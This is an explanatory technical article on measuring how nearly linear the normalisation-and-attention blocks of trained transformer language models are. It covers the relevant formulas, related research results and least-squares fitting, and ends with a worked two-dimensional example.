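# Approximate linearity of normalisation and attention blocks in trained language models: how to measure it and where it breaks down

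## What the normalisation and attention block computes

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It represents each token as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of layers. The first half of each layer consists of a normalisation step, which brings the vector to a standard size, and self-attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. These two steps form the norm-attention block, which adds a vector called the update to the token's vector. Neither step is linear, but the block could still behave almost linearly on the text that a trained model actually processes. Multiplying a token's vector by one fixed matrix would then predict its update well.

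Such a matrix would summarise the block in d × d numbers, where d is the length of the vectors, however long the text. It would also take little compute to run, because it acts on each token separately, whereas attention compares each token with itself and every earlier one. For a text of 10,000 tokens, that is about 50 million comparisons, repeated many times in each layer. Some models already replace part of their attention with mechanisms that need less compute. An analyst could also use linear algebra to look for directions that the block amplifies or reverses, or multiply the matrix with those of other components to follow a signal through the model. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use products of this sort, which they call virtual weights, to work out how much of one layer's output another uses.

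### Linear and affine maps

A map f from vectors to vectors is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c f(x) for every number c. Any such map between lists of numbers amounts to multiplication by a fixed matrix. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 3). It sends their sum, (1, 1), to (3, 3), which is the sum of the two outputs.

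An affine map f(x) = Wx + b adds a constant vector b to the output of a linear map. With b = (1, −1), the three outputs become (3, −1), (2, 2) and (4, 2). The first two no longer sum to the third, since (3, −1) + (2, 2) = (5, 1), but a given change in the input still produces the same change in the output from any starting point. Researchers often call both kinds of map "linear", and they apply the word to several different maps inside a transformer.

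### The residual stream

The model first looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. Each sub-module then computes a vector and adds it to the running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. The residual stream has hundreds of entries per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Write $x_i$ for the vector of token i as it enters a layer, and N for normalisation. The layer makes two additions:

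$$x_i' = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}\big(N(x_1), \ldots, N(x_i)\big), \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{FFN}\big(N(x_i')\big).$$

The feed-forward network (FFN) processes each token separately. According to *Sightline* (2026), attention is the only operation in standard transformers that moves information from one token position to another.

In this arrangement, called pre-normalisation, the sub-modules receive normalised vectors, but the stream itself is not normalised. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes it as the default in modern language models and gives GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA as examples. The earliest transformers normalised after the addition instead. Some recent models, including OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), normalise a sub-module's output as well as its input, so the update passes through one more nonlinear step before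 it joins the stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the simple addition with "hyper-connections", which run several streams in parallel, and builds attention from two compressed variants. The formulas below hold for a plain pre-normalisation layer and need amending for these other designs.

### Normalisation

Two versions of the normalisation step are in wide use. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned gain γ and a learned offset β, entry by entry:

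$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta.$$

RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, drops the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. In the form common in language models it has no offset either:

$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}.$$

Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. When the entries already average zero, dividing by the standard deviation is the same as dividing by the root mean square. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) identifies when subtracting the mean is redundant, so that RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing the model's predictions.

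A small example shows why RMSNorm is not linear. The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so RMSNorm with γ set to all ones returns roughly (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the vector to (6, 8) also doubles the root mean square, so the output stays the same, whereas a linear map would double it. Zhang and Sennrich wanted this invariance to scale because they hypothesised that it is what makes LayerNorm work.

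LayerNorm is nonlinear only because it divides by the standard deviation σ. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, γ acts as a fixed diagonal matrix, and β is a constant. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything in LayerNorm apart from the rescaling is therefore one fixed affine map. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that treating σ as a constant makes LayerNorm affine, so its weights can be merged into the matrices that follow.

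The effect of the division therefore depends on how much the vectors differ in size. If all tokens entering a layer had vectors of the same size, RMSNorm would divide them all by the same number and would be exactly linear on those tokens. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes vectors that grow by orders of magnitude from the embedding to the last layers. This growth doesn't affect a matrix fitted at a single layer, because each layer can have its own matrix, but size differences among the tokens at that layer can make the fit less accurate.

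### Attention

Attention runs in several heads side by side, each with its own learned matrices. Write $n_i$ for the normalised vector $N(x_i)$. A head turns it into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q n_i, \qquad k_i = W_K n_i, \qquad v_i = W_V n_i.$$

These are much shorter than the vectors in the stream, often 64 or 128 entries. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token j up to and including i, and divides by the square root of the key length, $d_h$. This gives the scores $s_{ij}$. Later tokens get a score of minus infinity, the causal mask, so nothing flows backwards from text that comes afterwards. The softmax function then converts scores into attention weights:

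$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}.$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 3 become weights of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. If the last score rises from 3 to 4, the weights become about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94. The first two weights fall by more than half, although their scores have not changed.

Attention scores depend on the tokens' positions as well as their content. Many models use a rotary encoding, which adjusts the product of query and key according to the distance between the two tokens (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, *Large Language Models*, 2026). The same pair of vectors can therefore have a different score when the tokens are further apart.

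The head averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ brings the average back to the full length d. Both $W_V$ and $W_O$ stay fixed once training ends, so they combine into a single value-output matrix,

$$W_{VO} = W_O W_V,$$

which is d × d in size but has rank no higher than $d_h$. It determines what an attended token contributes, while queries and keys determine how much. Elhage and colleagues treat these as separable matters: which tokens the information comes from, and what information moves.

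### The update as one sum

Adding up the heads gives the whole update of token i:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, W^h_{VO}\, N(x_j).$$

The model then adds $\Delta_i$ to $x_i$. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the same double sum over heads and tokens but leaves out the normalisation.

Putting the RMSNorm formula in place of N makes the nonlinear parts easier to see. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix with γ on its diagonal, and let $M_h = W^h_{VO}\,\Gamma$. Then

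$$\Delta_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \frac{a^h_{ij}}{r(x_j)}\; M_h\, x_j.$$

Each $M_h$ is a fixed matrix. Only the number multiplying it, an attention weight divided by a vector's size, depends nonlinearly on the text. LayerNorm changes little. Its mean subtraction can be folded into $M_h$, and because the attention weights sum to one, its offset β contributes the same constant vector to every token, which an affine map can absorb. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, found the same structure in BERT, an older transformer that normalises after the addition. Outside BERT's feed-forward networks, the nonlinear computations all reduce to scalar corrections.

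Those scalars depend on the input vectors, so the block is nonlinear. The vector $x_j$ enters the formula directly, through the division by its own size, and through the attention weights, which depend on the key of token j, the query of token i and, through the softmax, every other token in view. Baptista and colleagues call the resulting map "highly nonlocal, as well as nonlinear". The additive form of the residual stream does not remove this nonlinearity. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* considers adding a vector to the stream at one layer. All the later sub-modules receive altered inputs and respond to them nonlinearly, so the resulting change in the final state is not the added vector or any simple function of it.

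The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 in every head and its update is $\left(\sum_h M_h\right) x_1 / r(x_1)$. Attention is exactly linear there, and the division by $r(x_1)$ is the only nonlinearity. If a head at a later token spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens in view, the weights don't depend on content, and the head's output is linear in the normalised vectors of those tokens taken together. But the output also depends on the other tokens' vectors, so a matrix applied to $x_i$ alone can predict it only as far as the average of those vectors is nearly constant or can be estimated from $x_i$.

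### Prompts and generated text

A model can process every position in a prompt in parallel because all the tokens are available from the start. The causal mask keeps each position independent of later ones. When the model generates text, it works one token at a time. It produces a probability for every possible next token, software picks one (the most probable, or a random draw), and that token is added to the input for the next step. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines an autoregressive model by this loop, in which the output at one position becomes the input at the next.

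The formula for $\Delta_i$ is the same whether the model is processing a whole prompt or generating one token at a time, but replacing the block with a matrix would save a different amount of computation in each case. Over a whole prompt, the number of query-key comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. During generation, the software normally stores the earlier keys and values, so each head needs only one comparison per token in view for each new token.

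Because the formula is the same for prompts and replies, we can study the updates in recorded text without generating it again. One pass over the recorded prompt and reply is enough. *Sightline* uses this technique, called teacher forcing, to analyse recorded model calls. However, a matrix that fits the vectors of a prompt may not fit those of a reply, because a reply consists of tokens that the model rated as likely, while a prompt can be anything somebody typed.

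### Least squares

Suppose a researcher has run some text through a model and recorded many pairs of a token's vector $x_i$ and its update $\Delta_i$. Least squares picks the matrix W and constant b that make the total squared error,

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i - W x_i - b \rVert^2,$$

as small as possible. Squaring means that one large miss costs more than several small ones. Standard linear algebra gives the best W and b directly, without gradual training. Mickus and colleagues applied the method to a different part of the transformer, the feed-forward networks of BERT, with almost 900,000 tokens from 10,000 sentences of the Europarl corpus.

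Least squares always returns a linear fit, even when the true relation is not linear. For example, the best straight line for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 and their squares is 4x − 10/3. It predicts 0.67, 4.67 and 8.67, which are fairly close to the true values of 1, 4 and 9, but at x = 10 it predicts 36.67 instead of 100. Similarly, a matrix fitted to a norm-attention block can be accurate over the range of vectors used in the fit and badly wrong outside it.

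## Decide which map is to be tested for linearity

A least-squares fit needs a definite input and output, and a norm-attention block has several possible choices for each. Two researchers could run the same text through the same layer and disagree about how linear it is because they fitted different maps or meant different things by "linear".

### Inputs and outputs

The output can be the update $\Delta_i$ or the vector after the addition, $x_i + \Delta_i$. Both choices give the same error vectors, because if W is the best matrix for the update, then W + I is the best matrix for the sum, where I is the identity matrix. The scores differ because the sum contains a copy of the input, which a linear map can reproduce exactly.

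The input can be the raw vector $x_i$ or the normalised vector $n_i$. A matrix applied to $x_i$ must approximate both the division by the vector's size and the effect of the attention weights. With $n_i$, the division has already been done, so only attention can cause error in the fit. For example, the first token's update is exactly linear in $n_1$ but not in $x_1$. Which input is better depends on the purpose. Normalisation takes very little compute, so an engineer who wants a faster model can keep it and replace only the attention. An analyst who wants to multiply the matrices of several layers together needs to include normalisation in the fit, because otherwise a nonlinear step remains between one matrix and the next.

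Finally, the map can take one token's vector or the vectors of the whole sequence. A general affine map on sequences has a separate d × d matrix for every pair of positions. For vectors of 4,096 entries and a text of 1,000 tokens, these matrices contain about 8.4 trillion numbers, compared with 17 million for a single token-wise matrix. Fitting a map to whole sequences therefore requires restricting its form.

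### Four claims that share a word

Researchers who call attention linear may be making any of four claims. For each claim, the table gives the formula that replaces the update, in the notation of the previous section.

| Claim | Formula for the update of token i | What still depends on the text, apart from the input vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token-wise matrix | $W x_i + b$ | Nothing |
| Fixed averaging across tokens | $\sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \bar a^h_{ij}\, M_h\, x_j / r(x_j)$ | The division by each vector's size |
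| Exact matrices for one input | $\sum_{j \le i} J_{ij}\, x_j$ | Every matrix $J_{ij}$ |
| Linear attention | $\sum_h \sum_{j \le i} (k^h_j \cdot q^h_i)\, W^h_{VO}\, n_j$ | The weights, which are products of token vectors |

A fixed token-wise matrix is the most demanding of these, because the same W and b must fit every token at every position in every text.

Fixed averaging keeps the other tokens but replaces each attention weight $a_{ij}$ with a constant $\bar a_{ij}$ that depends only on the two positions. Elhage and colleagues write a head in a form that is linear in the whole sequence once its attention weights are fixed.

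In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention weights with their average over many inputs, then evaluated several pretrained transformers on six tasks. With no input-dependent attention left, performance fell by an average of 8% relative to a baseline with the original attention. Replacing half of the attention matrices reduced performance little or not at all. However, the better models lost more than the weaker ones, so the 8% figure may not hold for today's much stronger models.

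This result doesn't show that a token-wise matrix would work. For example, if a head always attends to the previous token, its attention weights are constant, so fixed averaging reproduces it perfectly. A token-wise matrix has to predict the previous token from the current one, which is fairly easy for "York", since it usually follows "New", but almost impossible for "the".

### Exact matrices that change with every input

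In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden shows that a set of matrices can reproduce a language model's output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. He demonstrates this on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each set of matrices is valid for only one text, so the result does not settle the question of linearity.

The construction works because every operation in these models has the form A(x)·x, where x is the input and A(x) is a matrix that depends on it. For RMSNorm, A(x) is the gain divided by the vector's size. For attention, it consists of the attention weights and the value matrix. The feed-forward network has a similar form, since its activation function multiplies each number by a factor that depends on that number. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes every A(x) at its value from that run, and then differentiates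 the output with respect to the input vectors. Freezing a quantity means telling the software to treat it as a constant when computing derivatives ("detach" in the widely used PyTorch library). Freezing doesn't change the output. The derivatives form one matrix per input token, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian (a Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives). Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding up the results gives the model's output.

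For a single norm-attention block, the matrices can be written down without any differentiation:

$$J_{ij} = \sum_h \frac{a^h_{ij}}{r(x_j)}\, M_h.$$

This is the formula for the update again, with the frozen scalars gathered into a matrix for each pair of tokens.

With all gains set to one, RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, which is about 3.54 for (3, 4). The detached Jacobian there is therefore about 0.283 times the identity, and it correctly maps (3, 4) to (0.85, 1.13). At (6, 8), the detached Jacobian is about 0.141 times the identity and also gives the correct output. But applying the Jacobian from (3, 4) to (6, 8) gives (1.70, 2.26), twice the correct output.

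The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, fails even at the point where it is computed. At (3, 4) it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.181 & -0.136 \\ -0.136 & 0.102 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying it by (3, 4) gives zero. The reason is that lengthening the vector a little leaves the output of RMSNorm where it was, so the derivative in that direction vanishes. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the corresponding result for LayerNorm. They multiplied each entry of a vector by the derivative of the model's output with respect to it, and added up the products. Passing back through LayerNorm shrinks this sum by the factor ε/(ε + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the entries and ε is the tiny stabilising constant, and with ε at zero nothing is left.

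Ali and colleagues had already used the freezing trick for another purpose. They wanted to divide a prediction into shares, one for each input token, that add up to the model's output. They found that attention and LayerNorm were the main obstacles, and freezing the attention weights and the divisor removed them. They point out that freezing also disconnects the query from the output, so the query gets no share. The frozen matrices reproduce what the block computed but leave out how a token's vector affects the attention weights.

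The remaining error in Golden's reconstruction comes from rounding. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), gives errors of about $10^{-3}$ in half precision, about $10^{-6}$ in single precision and below $10^{-13}$ in double precision. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as expected for an algebraic identity.

Such an identity is no evidence for a fixed map, because almost any function has one. Squaring sends 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 4 and 9, and it is "exactly linear" in this sense: multiply 1 by 1, 2 by 2 and 3 by 3. For any function f from vectors to vectors, and any input x other than zero, the matrix

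$$A(x) = \frac{f(x)\, x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

sends x to f(x) exactly. Golden's matrices are more informative than this one, since they follow the model's own computation, but their exactness has the same source. The paper itself calls the model "pointwise" linear. The matrices need recomputing for every sequence, and according to Golden they are extremely different even a short distance away.

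A detached Jacobian computed for one phrase can carry that phrase's subject into other text, as one of Golden's pilot experiments shows. Golden computed the matrix at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the input vectors of other phrases, and mixed the result into the model's state. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B went on to describe a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. This effect is useful for steering a model but would be a defect in a general summary of a layer.

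Comparing the detached Jacobians across many texts could still provide evidence about a fixed map. A token-wise matrix would work if $J_{ii}$ hardly varied and the combined contribution of the earlier tokens were nearly constant, or if whatever did vary could be estimated from $x_i$.

### Linear attention

Linear attention is a different mechanism that drops the softmax. In the simplest version, the weight on token j is the dot product of its key with the query of token i. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), defines it this way. The weights can be negative and no longer sum to one.

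Linear attention is useful in practice because its sum can be regrouped. The model keeps a running matrix $\sum_j v_j k_j^\top$ and multiplies the query by it, instead of comparing the query with every earlier key. The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, so the total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square.

Linear attention is not linear in the tokens' vectors, because it multiplies them together. If each token is a single number and all the learned weights are 1, the output at the second token of the text (1, 2) is (1 × 2) × 1 + (2 × 2) × 2 = 10. Doubling the text to (2, 4) gives (2 × 4) × 2 + (4 × 4) × 4 = 80, whereas a linear map would give 20. Linear attention is linear in the query if the rest of the text stays fixed, but the matrix that multiplies the query is built from that text and changes with it.

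Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether trained softmax attention behaves like linear attention. Their transformers had feed-forward networks and LayerNorm, like language models, but learned to predict sequences of numerical vectors, each a fixed linear function of the one before. The researchers trained a linear attention layer to reproduce the outputs of one softmax layer with the smallest squared error, then replaced the softmax layer with it and measured how well the model still predicted. In the first layer the replacement did not work as well as the original, but from the second layer onwards it worked almost as well, provided the vectors had enough dimensions.

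The first layer also shows that two meanings of "linear" can differ widely. In a seven-layer model, von Oswald and colleagues found that the first layer attends to the current and previous tokens regardless of their content, so fixed averaging should describe it well. But it was the only layer that linear attention couldn't imitate. The researchers attribute this to the layer copying the previous token almost exactly, which softmax does easily.

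These were small models on synthetic data, and conversions of real language models have gone differently. *Linearizing Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method for replacing softmax in existing models with a form of linear attention that first passes queries and keys through a small learned layer. After further training on 100 billion tokens, a converted Mistral 7B averaged 64.0 on six benchmarks, down from 72.4. Its score on one of the six, MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge, fell from 62.4 to 34.2.

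A test on a smaller model, with a billion parameters, suggests that the original attention was not close to this form, even though most of the ability survived. When the researchers trained only the newly added weights and left the rest unchanged, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, dropped from 62.1 to 33.2, where random guessing would score 25. Training all the weights brought the score back to 57.0. The researchers conclude that the new attention does not approximate the old, and the converted model works because its other parts adapt.

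### Very long prompts

There is a setting in which softmax attention does turn into a token-wise affine map. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, study a single head whose tokens are independent random draws from one distribution, ignoring positions and the causal mask. As the prompt gets longer, the weighted average over its tokens approaches an average over the distribution itself. If the distribution is Gaussian, with mean m and covariance matrix C, a result they take from Castin and colleagues gives the limit. In the notation used here, and with the scores divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$ as usual, a head's output for the vector n is

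$$W_{VO}\, m \;+\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\, W_{VO}\, C\, W_K^\top W_Q\, n.$$

The first term is a constant and the second is a fixed matrix times n. Softmax weights each token z in proportion to $\exp(\theta \cdot z)$, where θ depends linearly on the query. Reweighting a Gaussian this way gives another Gaussian with the same covariance C and moves the mean from m to m + Cθ, so the exponential disappears. In one dimension, with tokens from a standard normal distribution and all learned weights set to 1, a query of 0.5 gives an output of 0.5 and a query of 1 gives 1.

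The formula predicts what a fitted matrix should look like, and it explains how a nonlinear mechanism like softmax could look affine in measurements. But the matrix depends on the covariance C, and the constant depends on the mean m. If every text has its own mean and covariance, attention is affine within each text, but no single matrix fits all texts. Boursier and Boyer later consider prompts that each have their own distribution, as prompts must when each one poses a new task.

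They also bound the error for prompts of finite length L, for a wider class of distributions that includes centred Gaussians. The expected squared difference from the infinite-prompt output is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\ln L}{L^{\,c/\sigma^2}},$$

where σ now measures how widely the tokens spread and c depends on the dimension and on the head's matrices. The bound can shrink slowly. If the exponent were 0.1, then even without the logarithm, halving it would take a prompt 1,024 times as long. Tokens in real text are not independent draws either, so whether a trained head comes close to this limit is a matter for measurement.

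### Predicting one head from another

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another kind of linearity, between attention heads. The researchers ran 150 sequences of web text, about 30,000 tokens, through several models and recorded the query, key and value vectors of every head. They then used least squares to predict one head's vectors from those of other heads for the same token. Using the five best predictors for each head from the same or earlier layers, they got a mean R² of 0.76 for keys in Llama 3.1 8B. In the same model before training, predicting one head's keys from those of a single other head gave an average R² below 0.05.

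This concerns the relation between two intermediate results, whereas a linear fit of the block relates its input to its output. Within a layer, every key is an exact linear function of the normalised vector, $k_i = W_K n_i$, both before and after training, and there is no softmax between one head's key and another's. One key can fail to predict another only because it has fewer entries than the normalised vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a key has 128 entries and the normalised vector has 4,096, so a random key captures about 3% of the vector's variance if that variance is evenly spread. This is consistent with the low figure before training. The rise during training means that the heads' keys come to depend on overlapping parts of the vector. The researchers found that the key matrices within a layer increasingly overlap during training, while the value matrices stay nearly separate.

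The finding lets software store the keys and values of only some heads and reconstruct the rest. This halves the memory that keys and values take up, but lowers average accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Even if a layer's keys were perfectly predictable, though, its attention weights could still vary sharply from one text to the next.

### Why no affine map works on all inputs

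For maps that start from the raw vectors, a short proof limits what any fit can achieve. Set the stabilising constant ε to zero and multiply a token's vector x by a number c greater than zero. Its root mean square also grows by the factor c, so the two cancel:

$$N(cx) = \gamma \odot \frac{cx}{c\, r(x)} = N(x).$$

Doubling the input to RMSNorm doesn't change its output, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both map to about (0.85, 1.13). The same is true of LayerNorm, because the mean and standard deviation scale with the input. The attention block's update doesn't change either, because its queries, keys and values are all computed from normalised vectors.

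Now suppose that the update were equal to Wx + b for every possible x. The inputs x and cx must produce the same update, so

$$W(cx) + b = Wx + b, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad (c - 1)\,Wx = 0.$$

With c = 2 this gives Wx = 0 for every x, so W is zero and the update is b for every token. The same argument applies to maps on whole sequences if x is all the tokens' vectors concatenated. A block that was affine on all inputs would therefore add the same vector at a given position in every text, which would give later layers no information about the text.

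Including the residual connection doesn't help, because the only affine map then allowed is x + b. The argument doesn't apply to a map that starts from the normalised vector $n_i$, because rescaling x leaves $n_i$ unchanged. For example, the first token's update is linear in $n_1$ but not constant.

In real models ε is slightly above zero, which makes little difference. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) writes normalisation, for vectors whose entries average zero, as multiplication by a number that depends only on the vector's length:

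$$\phi(\lVert x \rVert) = \left( \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{d} + \varepsilon \right)^{-1/2}.$$

When the vector is very short, ε makes up most of the divisor, so the divisor is nearly constant and normalisation is close to linear. With ε at 0.00001, a common setting, this happens only when the vector's root mean square is well below 0.003. The vector (3, 4) is far above that, and doubling it changes the output by only about 3 parts in 10 million.

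The proof compares a vector with a rescaled copy of itself, but a trained model may never produce both. If the only inputs are (3, 4) and (4, 3), which have the same length, RMSNorm multiplies both by 0.283. If the inputs also include (6, 8) and (8, 6), no affine map fits all four exactly, but the best one still has an R² of 0.9. At (30, 40), far from all four inputs, that fit gives about (0.14, 1.84), while RMSNorm gives (0.85, 1.13).

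Approximate linearity therefore depends on the inputs a block receives as well as on the block itself. It means that some W and b make the average error small over vectors from a particular kind of text, at a particular layer of a particular model.

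## Collect activations and fit the matrix

To fit a matrix to a norm-attention block, a researcher chooses some text, runs it through the model, and records the block's input and update for each token. The researcher then sets some documents aside for testing and solves a least-squares problem on the rest. Most of the decisions come before the least-squares step, because the fit holds only for vectors like those used to produce it.

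### The text

Researchers who compress language models face the same choice, because many compression methods adjust a model using its activations on a small sample of text, called the calibration data. This is conventionally a random sample of web text, according to *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026).

The text used to fit a matrix can determine whether the matrix is useful. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, replaced the attention in eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B with fitted maps and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 7.18 with maps fitted to Wikipedia and 9.57 with maps fitted to web text. Deleting the attention in eight layers gave about 7.4, so the maps fitted to web text were worse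 than no maps. The two sets of maps also differed in one of the eight layers, so the choice of text may not explain the whole gap.

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) found a milder effect in *Jump to Conclusions*. They fitted matrices that predict a model's final vectors from those of earlier layers, then swapped the matrices fitted to Wikipedia with those fitted to news. The swap made almost no difference for BERT, but for GPT-2 the predicted next token matched the model's own choice 5.5% to 8% less often, in relative terms.

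Another choice is whether to use text written by people or generated by the model. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali et al., 2025) compared the two for a matrix that replaces several whole layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. With web text, the shortened model averaged 56% on a set of benchmarks and had a perplexity of 26.7. With a set of instructions and answers from ChatGPT, the average rose to 62% and perplexity fell to 21.2. When Llama wrote the answers itself, perplexity fell to 13.6, but the benchmark average also fell slightly, to 61%.

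A model's own output has a clearer advantage when the model reasons at length before answering. In *Think Before You Prune*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used calibration data to choose which half of the weights to remove from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The pruned model answered 35.1% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly when the calibration data was the model's own reasoning about mathematics problems, and 24.4% when it was the written solutions to those problems. The advantage over written solutions disappeared when they cut the reasoning and kept only the final answers. Fitting a matrix is a different task from pruning, but it also depends on which activations the sample contains.

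An engineer who wants to speed up a chatbot should fit the matrix to conversations that include the chatbot's replies. Someone who wants to describe the block in general needs a mixture of texts, with each token labelled by source so that the error can be measured separately for each kind of text.

### Which tokens to record

Most software for running models lets a researcher attach a "hook", a small function that copies a vector as it passes a given point. One hook copies the block's input, before or after normalisation, and another copies the update before the model adds it to the residual stream. In a plain pre-normalisation layer, the researcher can easily check that the hooks are in the right place by confirming that the raw input plus the update equals the vector that enters the second half of the layer.

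Yom Din and colleagues recorded one random position from each of 9,000 sentences. Erdogan and colleagues used all 524,288 positions in 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Taking one position per text gives nearly independent samples but wastes most of the computation, because it discards the activations at earlier positions, which the model has to compute anyway. Using every position gives far more samples for the same computation, but neighbouring tokens attend to largely the same earlier text, so 2,048 tokens from one document carry less information than one token from each of 2,048 documents. A good compromise is to take a few dozen random positions from each of many documents.

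Text length also matters, because attention averages over more tokens in longer texts. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, half the tokens have more than a thousand before them, whereas a token in a single sentence may have ten. A matrix fitted to texts of one length can therefore fail on texts of the other.

The first token has to be considered separately because its vector can be extremely long. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) reports an average length of about 932 for first tokens after the second layer of Llama 2 7B, compared with 47 for ordinary later tokens. At those lengths, the first token would account for about 16% of the total squared length in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, and about 95% in a sentence of 20. These long vectors also point in almost the same direction whatever the text, so a fit to raw vectors includes one direction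 with enormous variance, from which we learn little about ordinary tokens. Normalising the input before fitting removes the difference in length.

If the same matrix is used for every token, the fit must include the first token of each sequence. Another option is to leave first tokens out and compute their updates exactly, since a first token attends only to itself. Either way, it helps to report the error with and without first tokens.

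The training and test sets should contain different documents. If tokens from one document are in both sets, the test tokens share a topic, names and most of the vectors they attend to with training tokens. A matrix can then score well by capturing features of those particular documents. A third set of documents, for validation, is useful for choosing settings such as the strength of the ridge penalty described below.

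### The least-squares solution

Let X be a token's input vector, raw or normalised, and Y its update, and let E denote the average over the training tokens. Least squares chooses W and b to minimise

$$E\,\lVert Y - WX - b \rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

$$b = E[Y] - W\,E[X],$$

so the average input maps to the average update. Substituting this b leaves only deviations from the averages:

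$$E\,\lVert (Y - E[Y]) - W (X - E[X]) \rVert^2.$$

Two matrices summarise what the data contribute to the choice of W:

$$C_{XX} = E\big[(X - E[X])(X - E[X])^\top\big], \qquad C_{YX} = E\big[(Y - E[Y])(X - E[X])^\top\big].$$

The covariance matrix $C_{XX}$ describes the inputs alone. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells show which entries rise and fall together. The cross-covariance matrix $C_{YX}$ has a row for each entry of the update and a column for each entry of the input, and shows how the two vary together. The derivative of the squared error with respect to W is $-2C_{YX} + 2WC_{XX}$. Setting it to zero gives

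$$W = C_{YX}\, C_{XX}^{-1}.$$

Erdogan and colleagues use this solution and call it by its signal processing name, the linear minimum mean squared error estimator. Its errors are uncorrelated with every entry of the input, so no further linear adjustment can reduce the mean squared error.

The best predictor of any form, linear or not, is E[Y | X], the average update over all tokens with the same input vector. The error of the linear fit therefore has two parts:

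$$E\,\lVert Y - WX - b\rVert^2 = E\,\lVert Y - E[Y \mid X]\rVert^2 + E\,\lVert E[Y \mid X] - WX - b\rVert^2.$$

The first term arises because the same input vector can receive different updates depending on the earlier tokens. No function of X alone can remove this term. Only the second term measures curvature, so a large error doesn't by itself show that the update is a strongly nonlinear function of the token's own vector.

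### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that four tokens have these inputs and updates:

| Input X | Update Y | Prediction WX + b |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) |
| (4, 2) | (3, 5) | (3, 4) |

The average input is (2, 1) and the average update is (2, 2). Subtracting these averages and multiplying out gives

$$C_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C_{YX} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C_{XX}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

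and therefore

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean squared error is 1 and the total variance of the updates is 6, so R², the share of variance the fit accounts for, is about 0.83.

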